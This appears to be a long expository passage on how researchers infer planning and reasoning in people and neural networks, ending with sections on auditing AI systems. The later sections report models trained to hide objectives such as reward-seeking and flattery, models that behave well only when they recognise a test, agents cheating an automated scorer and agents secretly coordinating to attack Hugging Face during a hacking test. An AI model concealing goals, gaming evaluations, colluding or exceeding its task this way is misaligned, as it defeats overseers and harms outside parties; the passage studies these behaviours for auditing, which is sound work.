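A Sokoban network with 1.29 million parameters is far smaller than a language model, and researchers know in advance what its plans should look like. In language models, they have mostly studied much shorter plans, often for writing rhyming verse.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that activity representing "rabbit" was present before the model began the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model more often ended the line with words such as "habit" and also changed the words before the ending, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues object that this evidence rests on a few persuasive examples from a private model, so other researchers can't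 reproduce it.

A simpler case in open models has better support. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model has to represent "accountant" before it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen call this planning only if an internal representation of the later word causes the model to write both that word and a suitable lead-up to it. For "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of "Austin" wouldn't be enough, because the model could write "is" without representing the city that comes next.

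The researchers used transcoders, which are extra networks that translate a layer's activity into features, each meant to represent one concept. The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made the model less likely to write "an" in cases where it had done so correctly. In cases where it had chosen the wrong article, multiplying them by five made "an" more likely. Boosting random features did not have this effect.

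The edits had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", perhaps because the models write "a" by default. One objection is that the "accountant" feature might favour "an" directly, with no planning in between. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed while editing the planning features. The effect became much weaker, which suggests that the planning features' influence normally passes through intermediate features for choosing "a" or "an". Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. They reply that the model also chooses correctly between "there is" and "there are" before a number, where that explanation is much less plausible.

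### Disagreement about rhymes

Writing a whole line towards a rhyme is harder, and the evidence that open models do it is mixed. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activations for lines ending in one rhyme from those for lines ending in another, scaled the difference, and added it to the activations at a single position at or near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme at the end of the second line in nearly all the models. They conclude that such planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

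But the edit would also work on a model that doesn't plan. If the model uses the first line only when it chooses the rhyme, changing its representation of that line will still change the rhyme. So Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill in the final word again. It chose the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the second line had been written to fit that word. The subject of the poem could explain part of this result, because a line about the moon may suggest "night" even if the model never planned to rhyme with "light".

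Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. When they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one, the larger models ended the line on the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. But the models reached the new rhyme just as easily from the start of the original line as from the start of a line written under the edit, so the edited lines didn't seem to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen traced the rhyme to a late step, in which the model detects that the line is about to end and retrieves the sound it needs from earlier in the text.

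In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) help explain the disagreement by testing where the models store the rhyme. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the rhyming word from activity at the line break, about eight words or parts of words before the model wrote it. They then used activation patching to replace that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme.

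| Model | Rhyme readable at the line break? | Effect of replacing activity there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | yes | new rhyme in up to 63% of cases |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | almost none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | almost none |

The last two models carried the rhyme forward but didn't seem to use that copy. They still depended on the last word of the first line. In Gemma, the rhyme began to depend on the line break instead about halfway through the network, and five components accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect researchers could produce there. The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of poems, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78. Even in Gemma, storing the rhyme at the line break doesn't prove that the model shaped the whole line to reach it.

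### Longer plans in larger models

These studies concern one word or one rhyme, while a game or route requires a series of decisions that depend on one another. Much of the evidence on such tasks in larger models comes from written reasoning. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), for example, found that models given pictures of mazes turn them into a grid in text and then work through possible paths one step at a time. The paper describes what the models write and doesn't look for a route in their activations.

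Anthropic reported in 2026 that a set of activity patterns in Claude, which it calls the J-space, affects performance on some demanding tasks. When its researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions. This is causal evidence from a large model, but it doesn't show that Claude stores a sequence of moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* leaves open to what extent language models plan routes through space internally. None of these studies read a route inside a model and replaced it with another, as the Sokoban researchers did.

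### Plans that don't determine the move

A network that uses its plans may not always follow them. Jenner and colleagues studied a chess network on puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They replaced the network's activity for individual squares and measured how much this lowered the probability of the right move. Replacing the activity for squares where later moves would land had unusually large effects, so the network was using information about future moves.

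*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and reports that learned preferences can override its look-ahead. An auditor could therefore correctly identify look-ahead in the network and still mispredict its move. An auditor could also mistakenly infer from a wrong move that the network didn't look ahead.

### Edits that confuse the network

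An edit can also put a network into a state it would never reach in normal use. In Sokoban, strong edits sometimes made the player move at random. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest this may be because they changed the plan for one square while the activity for other squares still fitted the old plan. If an edit has no effect, the network may not have used the information, or it may have corrected an obvious inconsistency. When the researchers stopped inserting a worse plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it.

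Activation patching reduces the problem because the inserted activity comes from a real run. But combining it with activity from another run can still be unnatural, as when a model has one rhyme in its first line and another at the line break. Random edits of the same size are a useful check because they should cause as much general disruption. The most convincing edits produce a specific and competent result. A disrupted Sokoban network might leave the short route, but it would be unlikely to push every box onto a target by the long one.

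### Incomplete explanations

Researchers may find a real mechanism but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to tell whether the known mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour by itself. Most current methods explain how a model produced a single word or part of a word, and are hard to extend to behaviour that unfolds over a long text.

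The Sokoban account is unusually detailed but incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and the channels outside the plan still had some effect on the solve rate. The known mechanism shows that the network plans at least some of the time, but a separate rule of thumb could still take over on some levels.

### Several explanations for the same network

A more basic problem is that two incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. Anderson thought physiological evidence might settle which format the mind uses. Researchers have the equivalent for a neural network, since they can inspect every activation, but even this may not be enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied small trained networks and found many circuits, or subsets of components, that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit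 also had several valid interpretations of what it computed. Strict causal tests did not reduce these to a single explanation.

The stopping game shows how this can happen. Suppose Player 1 gets 3 at A, 4 at B and less at C and D, as in games 1 and 2. A researcher finds a signal inside a network that is on whenever the network continues, and switching it off makes the network stop. The signal could mean "B is reachable", which forward reasoning would work out, or "continuing is worth more than stopping", which backward induction would work out. In every game with these payoffs for Player 1, the two statements are both true or both false, so the probe and the intervention give the same results whichever the signal means.

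A different set of games would distinguish between the two readings. If A is worth 4 and B is worth 3, Player 2 may still stop at B, but continuing can no longer be worth more than stopping. In such a game, the signal should be on under the first reading and off under the second. As in a behavioural test, the researcher has to choose inputs for which the explanations predict different results.

Some of the conflicting explanations that Méloux and colleagues found propose different algorithms, while others place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The location matters to someone who wants to edit the network, but someone who only wants to know its procedure can often ignore it. The networks they studied were very small, and it isn't clear whether larger networks doing more complicated tasks allow fewer explanations or more.

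*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can make completely different predictions about new data. It acknowledges that its criticism applies the statistical idea of identifiability only by analogy so far, because nobody has formally defined interpretability as a problem of statistical inference.

New data can at least rule out some of the candidates. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their Sokoban network only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. If its kernels extend routes one step at a time, strengthening them should help the network hold longer routes together. When they multiplied the kernels' weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. They also found the same kernels and the same competition between routes in four other networks they had trained separately.

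## Testing each method on procedures that are already known

When two explanations fit the same player or network, researchers usually have no independent record of the real procedure to show which is right. But they can measure how often a method identifies the right procedure by first testing it on cases where they chose the procedure themselves. For example, they can write a program that plays by a fixed rule, tell a person which strategy to use, or build a network that runs a known algorithm. A method that fails in these cases is unlikely to work where the procedure is unknown.

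### Recovery tests

Researchers usually check behavioural models with a recovery test. They simulate choices from each candidate procedure, fit all the candidates to every simulated data set, and count how often the procedure that generated the data fits best. Chen and colleagues did this with their lookahead rules for four-in-a-row.

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes simulations of five kinds of player, each choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines that pay out 20 and 80 per cent of the time. One player chooses at random, one stays after a win and switches after a loss, one learns the value of each machine, one tends to repeat its earlier choices, and one combines learning with repetition. In 100 simulations of each, the fitting method identified the random player every time but the combined player only 30 per cent of the time.

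The combined player is hard to identify partly because the method penalizes complicated models. It picks the model with the lowest value of

−2 log L + k log T,

where L is the highest probability the model can give to the observed choices, k is its number of adjustable parameters and T is the number of choices. The combined model has four parameters and the random one has one. With 1,000 choices, the combined model beats the random one only if it makes the choices about 31,600 times as probable. If a player hardly responds to what it has learned, its choices are nearly random and the combined model may not reach that figure.

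A researcher studying a real person has the reverse question, which is whether the model that fits best produced the choices. If all five procedures are equally common, it did so 54 per cent of the time when the random model fits best and 97 per cent of the time when the combined model does. These figures imply that the random model also fitted best for about 85 of the 400 data sets from other players, while the combined model did so for only about one. A method can therefore miss a procedure most of the time and still be reliable when it reports that procedure.

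The results also depend on how noisy the simulated players are. The models became much easier to tell apart when the players followed their preferences more strictly, so simulated players should be about as noisy as real ones. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* simulated its 12 models with parameters estimated from its participants' behaviour and recovered nearly all of them. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* reports a larger test, with 49,000 fits to 7,000 simulated data sets, but it excluded the parameter values closest to zero because they make a complex model behave like a simpler one. Excluding these values is a fair way to check that the analysis can detect a bias when there is one, though it makes the test easier than real cases, where some people may have only a slight bias.

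Estimates such as search depth need a similar check. Researchers simulate players with a known value and see whether fitting the model recovers it. The estimate can be wrong if the model leaves out a habit unrelated to the value being measured. When simulated players slightly favoured the machine on the left and the model ignored this, estimates of how fast they learned became much less accurate.

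Recovery tests are a best case because the true procedure is always among the candidates. When it is missing, a wrong candidate can win. Akam and colleagues' elaborate habit looked like planning until they added it to the list. Researchers can partly guard against this error by simulating the winning model and checking that it behaves like the player. *Ten simple rules* describes a simulated learner playing a task in which the good option occasionally became the bad one. A model that repeated earlier choices fitted the learner's choices better than one that switched after losses. But the repeating model ignored rewards, so when the researchers ran it on the task, it couldn't switch to the new good option as the learner had.

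### Identifying strategies from clicks

Simulations can also test process tracing. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*, built a program that infers people's strategies from their clicks in a route-planning task with hidden rewards. They went through people's click sequences one at a time and described 79 strategies, such as checking the final locations first and stopping after finding the best possible reward. The program calculates how probable the clicks are under each strategy and accounts for the fact that people often keep the same strategy from one trial to the next.

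With 2,500 simulated players completing 31 trials each, the program identified the exact strategy on 80 per cent of trials and its broader type, out of 13, on 92 per cent. This is impressive for a choice among 79 strategies, but every simulated player used one of those 79. The program might mistake someone using a different strategy for a person clicking at random, or for a user of the most similar known strategy.

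Jain and colleagues also tested the program on people whose strategies they had tried to influence. After each click, they told some participants which click they would have made under the best strategy. The program detected that strategy 58 per cent of the time in this group and 31 per cent of the time in a group without feedback. The program can therefore detect a change in how people search. The comparison doesn't measure the program's accuracy with people, though, because nobody knows which strategy each participant used.

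### Telling people which strategy to use

Researchers can get closer to a known answer by telling people which strategy to use. Day (2010), in *Examining the validity of the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm in identifying decision strategy*, tested a method that measures how well two sequences of looks line up, much like the edit distance in the Marble Drop study. The method identified people's strategies with 88 per cent accuracy.

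Krol and Krol (2017), in *A novel approach to studying strategic decisions with eye-tracking and machine learning*, question whether the method would work as well outside the experiment. Day had trained the participants extensively and told them which strategy to use, and people who choose their own strategy may move their eyes differently. Even the trained participants' eye movements differed from the model sequences Day had written for each strategy.

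Later experiments suggest that this is a serious problem. *Inducing Thought Processes* (2017) compared people who chose freely between gambles with people told to use a particular strategy, and found large differences in where they looked. One strategy was to maximize expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of 2 is worth 6 + 0.8 = 6.8. Since the calculation uses outcomes and probabilities equally, researchers commonly assume that people who do it will look at both equally. The participants didn't, even when told to use this strategy. One possible reason is that someone who has read "60 per cent" can work out the other probability without looking at it.

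In *Forward inference in risky choice*, Schoemann, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2019) also gave people strategies to use and found that some gaze measures matched those strategies less closely than decision theory predicts. Schoemann's dissertation, *The Trouble with Reverse Inference*, reports similar problems with mouse movements and finds that how these movements relate to people's decisions depends on the experimental procedure. A classifier that works well with one display may therefore do worse with another.

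But people may not use the strategy they were told to use. If someone told to calculate expected values just picks the gamble that looks better, their gaze may correctly reflect what they did, while the researcher's label is wrong. Checking whether they chose the option with the higher expected value would help, though a quick guess could also be right.

Krol and Krol avoided this problem by controlling what people knew. Their 92 participants chose one of two numbers, and in the simplest task they tried to match a computer's choice. In some trials, the computer followed a rule that the participant knew, and in others it chose at random. A classifier used response time, pupil size and how people divided their gaze between the numbers to identify the type of trial. Its accuracy was 67 per cent, or 90 per cent when it used averages over 15 trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

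The classifier identified what people knew about their opponent, not the steps in their reasoning. Some of its success may have come from detecting effort, since people took longer when they could work out the computer's choice. Krol and Krol then applied it to games between people. It classified a game in which one player wins by choosing a different number from the other as more like playing the predictable computer than a game in which both win by choosing the same number. This is surprising because players in the first game have a reason to be unpredictable. Those players may just have compared the two numbers more carefully, and there was no known answer to check the classifier against.

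### Comparing eye and mouse recordings

Researchers can use different recording methods on the same task to test whether the method changes what people do. In *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice*, Franco-Watkins and Johnson (2011) had 78 students make 40 choices between pairs of gambles, with eight numbers on the screen each time. A third of the students saw all the numbers while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. For another third, a number appeared only while they looked at it, and for the rest, only while the mouse was over it.

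| | All numbers visible | Revealed by gaze | Revealed by mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks per choice | 18.3 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Average length of a look | 271 ms | 475 ms | 574 ms |
| Share of the numbers looked at | 91.2% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Share of looks that returned to a number | 49.2% | 31.2% | 37.7% |

People in all three groups mostly moved between an outcome and its probability, in very similar patterns. The mouse and the eye tracker therefore gave similar evidence of which numbers people were combining. But using the mouse slowed people down, and hiding the numbers by either method made them less likely to look at the same number again.

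Hiding the numbers also has an advantage. Students who could see all eight numbers didn't look directly at about 0.7 of them on average, but they may have read some of those with their peripheral vision. An unopened box is therefore stronger evidence that someone didn't read a number than the lack of a direct look.

The method may also have affected some choices. Averaged over all the gambles, the groups' choices didn't differ significantly. But when one gamble offered a medium amount that was almost certain, the gaze-revealed group chose the riskier gamble 59 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the mouse group. When the medium amount was certain, the figures were 37 and 21 per cent. These differences need replication because Franco-Watkins and Johnson hadn't predicted them. Each gamble involved a single choice, so the experiment didn't test whether clicking changes how people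 plan several moves ahead.

### Networks built to run a known algorithm

Researchers can install a procedure in a neural network, though not in a person. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to create networks with known explanations. One is to compile a simple program into a network's weights, so that the network carries out exactly that program. The other is to choose an explanation in advance and train an ordinary network to conform to it.

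Suppose a researcher compiles backward induction for the stopping game into a network. The network must compute what Player 1 will get by continuing, which is 4 in game 1 and 2 in game 2. The researcher knows which activations hold this number, and an interpretability method should find them. If the researcher copies these activations from game 1 into a run on game 2, the network should change its move from "stop" to "continue", because 4 is more than the 3 available at A. The second approach, interchange intervention training, makes swaps like this and trains the network to give the output that the chosen explanation predicts.

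These networks are especially useful when several explanations pass the same tests, because the researcher knows which one is right. Other benchmarks test only one part of the work, such as dividing a network into meaningful components or describing what a component does. A method might find the right component and then describe it wrongly, so success on one of these benchmarks doesn't guarantee success on another.

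As with recovery tests, success on a compiled network is a best case, because the network runs one tidy program. A network that learns from examples may spread a calculation over many components or combine several rules of thumb. Training a network to follow a chosen explanation gives a more realistic test, but the network may depart from the explanation on inputs that the training didn't cover. Researchers have also tested auditors on language models trained with a hidden objective.

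### A microprocessor as a test case

A computer chip is another system whose workings people already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. The simulated chip ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, and they could record the state of every transistor.

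"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled transistors one at a time in a chip running video games, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling some transistors stopped one game but not the others. If the chip had been a brain, a researcher might have concluded that the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong were specialized for that game. But a transistor does a very simple job that isn't specific to any game, and one game may just happen to depend on an operation that the others don't need.

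Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods found interesting structure but didn't explain how the chip processes information. A chip is organized differently from a brain or a neural network, so the same methods may work better there. Still, the study shows that complete data, even with causal interventions, doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Making a specific change and correctly predicting the new behaviour is much stronger evidence about what a part does than showing that the system fails without it. The edits that made the Sokoban network solve a level by the longer route are this stronger kind of evidence.

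### What each method can establish

Researchers can also create partly known cases for written reasoning. The researchers who trained maze networks on swapped searches knew that the text described the wrong maze. With METR's clues, a right answer showed that the model had almost certainly used the clue. To test a step checker, researchers can put an error in a known line and see whether the checker finds it. None of these tests reveals the model's whole procedure.

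| Method | What is observed | Can cause be tested? | Does measuring alter the process? | Access needed | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed behavioural tests | Choices, errors and response times on selected tasks | Only the effect of changing the task | Usually little, though an unusual task may prompt an unusual approach | Ability to set the tasks | The best-fitting procedure is the real one, when the real one wasn't on the list |
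| Gaze and clicks | What information people look at, in what order and for how long | Partly, by hiding or changing information | Gaze recording has little effect if everything is visible; having to use a mouse slows people down, and the way hidden information is revealed may affect choices | A participant and recording equipment | A person used a number because they looked at it |
| Written reasoning | The text a model writes before its answer | Yes, by editing the text and letting the model continue | Reading it does not, but asking for it can, because the text becomes part of the input | The full text, and a way to return an edited version to the model | The text describes how the model found its answer |
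| Step checks | Whether each written step is correct | No | Not if done afterwards, but rewarding good steps in training can change the model | The written steps and a competent checker | Valid steps must have produced the answer |
| Network internals | Activations and weights | Yes, by editing them | Reading them does not, but edits can put the network in an unnatural state | The network itself | The network uses a piece of information because a probe can find it |

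### Why a probe is not an eye tracker for networks

Eye-tracking and interpretability both examine how a person or network reached an answer, but gaze mainly shows what information a person took in. An eye tracker can record that Player 1 looked at Player 2's payoffs at B and C, but not Player 1's conclusion that Player 2 will stop at B. Inside a network, that conclusion may be present as a pattern of activations that researchers can read.

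Researchers can also change the predicted reply. With a person, they can change a payoff on the screen and see whether the next move changes, but this also affects everything else the person works out from that payoff. With a network, they can leave the payoffs alone and change only the predicted reply. They can also run the network again from exactly the same state, whereas a person remembers the first attempt.

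Eye movements are easier to interpret than activations in one respect, because researchers can see which marble someone is looking at. They have to work out what an activation represents, and they may get it wrong. Internal measurements can reveal much more than gaze, but only if researchers interpret them correctly.

### Why agreement between different methods matters

Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues recommend combining methods so one can compensate for another's weaknesses. Collecting more data with a single method reduces random errors, but not errors the method makes every time.

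Suppose everyone who reasons forwards in the stopping game looks from left to right, and so does one in five people who use backward induction, out of reading habit. Seeing someone look from left to right favours forward reasoning by 5 to 1. If the people with this habit look that way in every game, recording a thousand more games from the same person leaves the ratio at 5 to 1.

A researcher could instead time the player in games where A holds their highest payoff, so that forward reasoning ends at once. Suppose one in five people who use backward induction also finish quickly, for reasons unrelated to their reading habits. Someone who looks from left to right and finishes quickly is then 25 times as likely to be reasoning forwards as backwards. But if the backward reasoners who look from left to right were the same people who finish quickly, the second test would add nothing and the odds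 would still be 5 to 1.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) similarly argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that eye-tracking and think-aloud data help reveal hidden mental processes only if they contain information that people's ordinary behaviour doesn't already provide. Agreement between eye and mouse recordings is useful for detecting equipment problems, but both can miss what people work out in their heads. A probe and an edit based on it can also share a mistake about which activations matter.

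The two kinds of evidence in the H-maze experiment were more independent. Ramadan and colleagues inferred people's strategy from their errors, then predicted the eye movements it would produce. They tested this prediction on new participants because the original ones had taken part online, where their eyes couldn't be tracked. A wrong assumption about people's memory could have distorted the analysis of errors, but it wouldn't have made the new participants look from one side to the other.

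Disagreement can be informative too. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people's choices fit prospect theory, but what they say while thinking aloud rarely does. They suspect that most researchers would dismiss the spoken evidence, although a theory of how people choose should explain both. In the taxi study, the network's routes were incoherent even though its activations contained a good map, and this mismatch helped Beckmann and colleagues find the cause of its errors.

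## What an auditor of AI reasoning can conclude

An auditor usually has to support a particular claim about an AI system, and some claims need much more evidence than others. The table covers four common claims. An action log records what an agent did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system gets these cases right | A check of each answer | Answers |
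| It will get cases right in new conditions | Tests in varied conditions, and signs that its procedure doesn't depend on the old ones | Freedom to choose the inputs, and often action logs, internals or details of its training |
| It did not use a forbidden consideration | Its decision stays the same when only that consideration changes | Freedom to choose the inputs, and internals for what the tests might miss |
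| Its stated reasons are the ones that determined its decision | Changing those reasons changes the decision as predicted | The full written reasoning and a way to edit it, or internals |

### A planner that passes every test

Suppose a company buys an AI agent to plan delivery rounds for a van. The agent receives a list of customers with deadlines, can look up driving times with a map tool, and returns an order of visits. An auditor gives it 500 rounds for which a good plan exists, simulates the agent's plan for each, and finds that every delivery arrives on time.

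But the agent doesn't plan ahead. It just visits customers in order of deadline. The test rounds all come from a city centre where every drive takes 10 minutes, and this shortcut can't fail there. The van reaches its first customer after 10 minutes and its second after 20, whatever the order. If an order meets every deadline but puts one customer right before another with an earlier deadline, the two can swap places. The customer with the earlier deadline then gets an earlier delivery, and the other gets a delivery time that met the earlier deadline and so meets the later one too. Repeated swaps put everyone in order of deadline without making anyone late.

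The auditor can conclude that the agent got these cases right. If the agent failed on 0.6 per cent of similar rounds, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 500 right in a row.

Then the company expands into the countryside. Customer Q lives 10 minutes from the depot, and customer P lives 10 minutes further along the same road. P's deadline is in 25 minutes and Q's is in 28. A van that stopped at Q and then P would reach them after 10 and 20 minutes. The agent sends the van past Q to P and then back, so it reaches Q after 30 minutes, 2 minutes late.

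More city-centre tests would never have revealed this problem, but the action log could have, because it would show that the agent never opened the map tool. As with the unopened boxes in Mouselab, an agent that never looks up the driving times can't be using them, unless it already knows them. Details of the agent's training might also have helped, for example by showing that driving times were equal in all its practice rounds.

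The agent's written reasoning might have misled the auditor. Suppose the agent wrote that it compared several orders and chose one that meets every deadline. The chosen order does meet every deadline, so the reasoning looks right. To find out whether the comparison mattered, the auditor could change the driving times in the text and let the agent continue from there. If the agent always returns the same order, the comparison probably doesn't determine its choice.

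Suppose the agent can also see how much each customer tips, but the company forbids it to use this information. The auditor can swap two customers' tips, keep everything else the same and run the agent several times on each version. If the order of visits changes consistently, the agent is using the tips. If the order stays the same, the agent may still use tips in other cases. For example, it might use them only to break ties between equal deadlines, which a test without such ties would not reveal.

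### The case for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a system's answers. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and activations and train it further. Grey-box access allows some of this. They also describe outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as its training data and internal test results.

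Their main argument is that a finite number of queries can't guarantee how a system will behave on other inputs unless the auditor makes further assumptions. White-box access gives auditors better ways to look for failures. Auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which lets them search for harmful inputs more efficiently than by guessing. They can also train the model on a few new examples to see whether it still has abilities its developer tried to remove.

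Access to a model's internals can also help support the claim that the model does not use some consideration. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier could not detect the user's politics from the model's activations. This standard is hard to meet, though. The classifier may miss information that another kind of classifier would find, and a model may represent the user's politics without letting them affect its answers.

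*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. It notes that black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat and avoid some risks of deeper access.

The most serious of these risks is a leaked model, which a rival could copy and criminals could misuse. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies are sharing less about their data and models to protect their competitive advantage. Outside researchers therefore often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may be able to see everything.

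Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. But they acknowledge that developers may find it harder to enforce secrecy on outsiders without new legal rules. Black-box access also carries risk, since outsiders have used it to extract training data and copy models' abilities.

They propose several compromises:

- **Remote analysis:** auditors send their analyses to the developer's servers and get back the results, but can't copy the weights.
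- **Mock models:** auditors develop their tests on a stand-in model, and the developer runs the finished tests on the real one.
- **Secure rooms:** auditors work with the full model on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. This costs more than remote access.
- **Legal duties:** contracts and regulators punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

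Remote analysis needs careful design because the results can reveal the weights. An auditor who learns that a weight multiplied by an activation of 2 gives 6 can work out that the weight is 3.

Auditors could also get other resources instead of deeper access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

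The value of access depended on the task. When the networks estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and larger networks helped more than deeper access. When they checked whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input, access was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to more layers didn't always help with new kinds of lie.

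The result about replaced answers affects every kind of audit, because an auditor who gets answers through the developer has to trust that they are real. However, the models audited in that test and the fairness test were small classifiers, so the trade-offs may differ for a large model that plans.

### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to seek high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access did not.

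This supports the case for deeper access, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The exercise also can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, which matters because a developer might be willing to share only one of them.

Exercises like this are hard to repeat because people can't search again for an objective they already know, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of training it with two methods of stopping the model from confessing it, which gave them 56 models.

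The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows its overall success rate with some of the tools. A "helper" is another language model that generates varied inputs.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the model continue pieces of text | 58.0% |
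| Chat, and a helper that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that supplies the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and edits to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box, which seems to count against Casper and colleagues' argument, although the tools let the agent do things an ordinary chat window doesn't, such as making the model continue raw text. Developers who want to support black-box audits may therefore need to give auditors more access than the public product provides.

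The results also depend on how well the agent used its tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. An interpretability tool found activity related to competitive programming, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A better auditor might have learned more from the same information.

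Even with these tools, the agent often failed. It did worst on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Its success rate on those models averaged 22.2 per cent across the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A clean audit can be weak evidence that a model is hiding nothing. Suppose an audit finds hidden behaviour 22 per cent of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. An auditor who is 50 per cent confident beforehand that a model is hiding something should still be 44 per cent confident after finding nothing. With a detection rate of 87 per cent, about the best in *AuditBench* for any tool on any type of model, that confidence would fall to about 12 per cent. Real hidden behaviour may be harder to find than planted behaviour, because the targeted training used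 to plant it can leave unusually clear traces.

Auditors can also take shortcuts. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded test in which GPT-6 Astra looks for flaws planted in medical prediction models. The AI auditor could have found a flaw from an error message without learning anything about the model's predictions, so the researchers made sure that flawed and clean models returned output in the same form for every call.

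### When a model recognizes a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. This is true only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that detects that it is being tested might behave well for that reason, and its answers would then be weak evidence of what it will do later.

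Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and badly whenever it doesn't. If it recognizes 99 per cent of tests, it has a 37 per cent chance of passing a hundred in a row. A hundred passes would then favour a model that always behaves well over this one by less than 3 to 1. The evidence may be even weaker if the tests share a feature that identifies them as tests, because the model might recognize all of them or none.

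Test recognition is harder to expose than an ordinary shortcut because the model may be responding to the fact that it is being tested, which is true in every test.

In a related case, one *AuditBench* model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and behaves normally with everyone else. The AI auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up on the clue. With this method, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on versions of the model with the weaker training against confessing.

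Auditors can make tests more realistic or examine records of ordinary use. Researchers have also tried editing models' activations so that the models behave as they would in ordinary use even when they recognize a test. As with other edits, an auditor would have to check that the change hadn't simply disrupted the model.

A model may notice that it is being tested even if its written reasoning doesn't mention this. Noticing a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that knew an automated program would score them responded by trying to cheat it.

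### Judging motives in the Hugging Face attack

These agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Although the agents were supposed to work separately, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

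METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used the agents' written reasoning to find out why. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning, not summaries.

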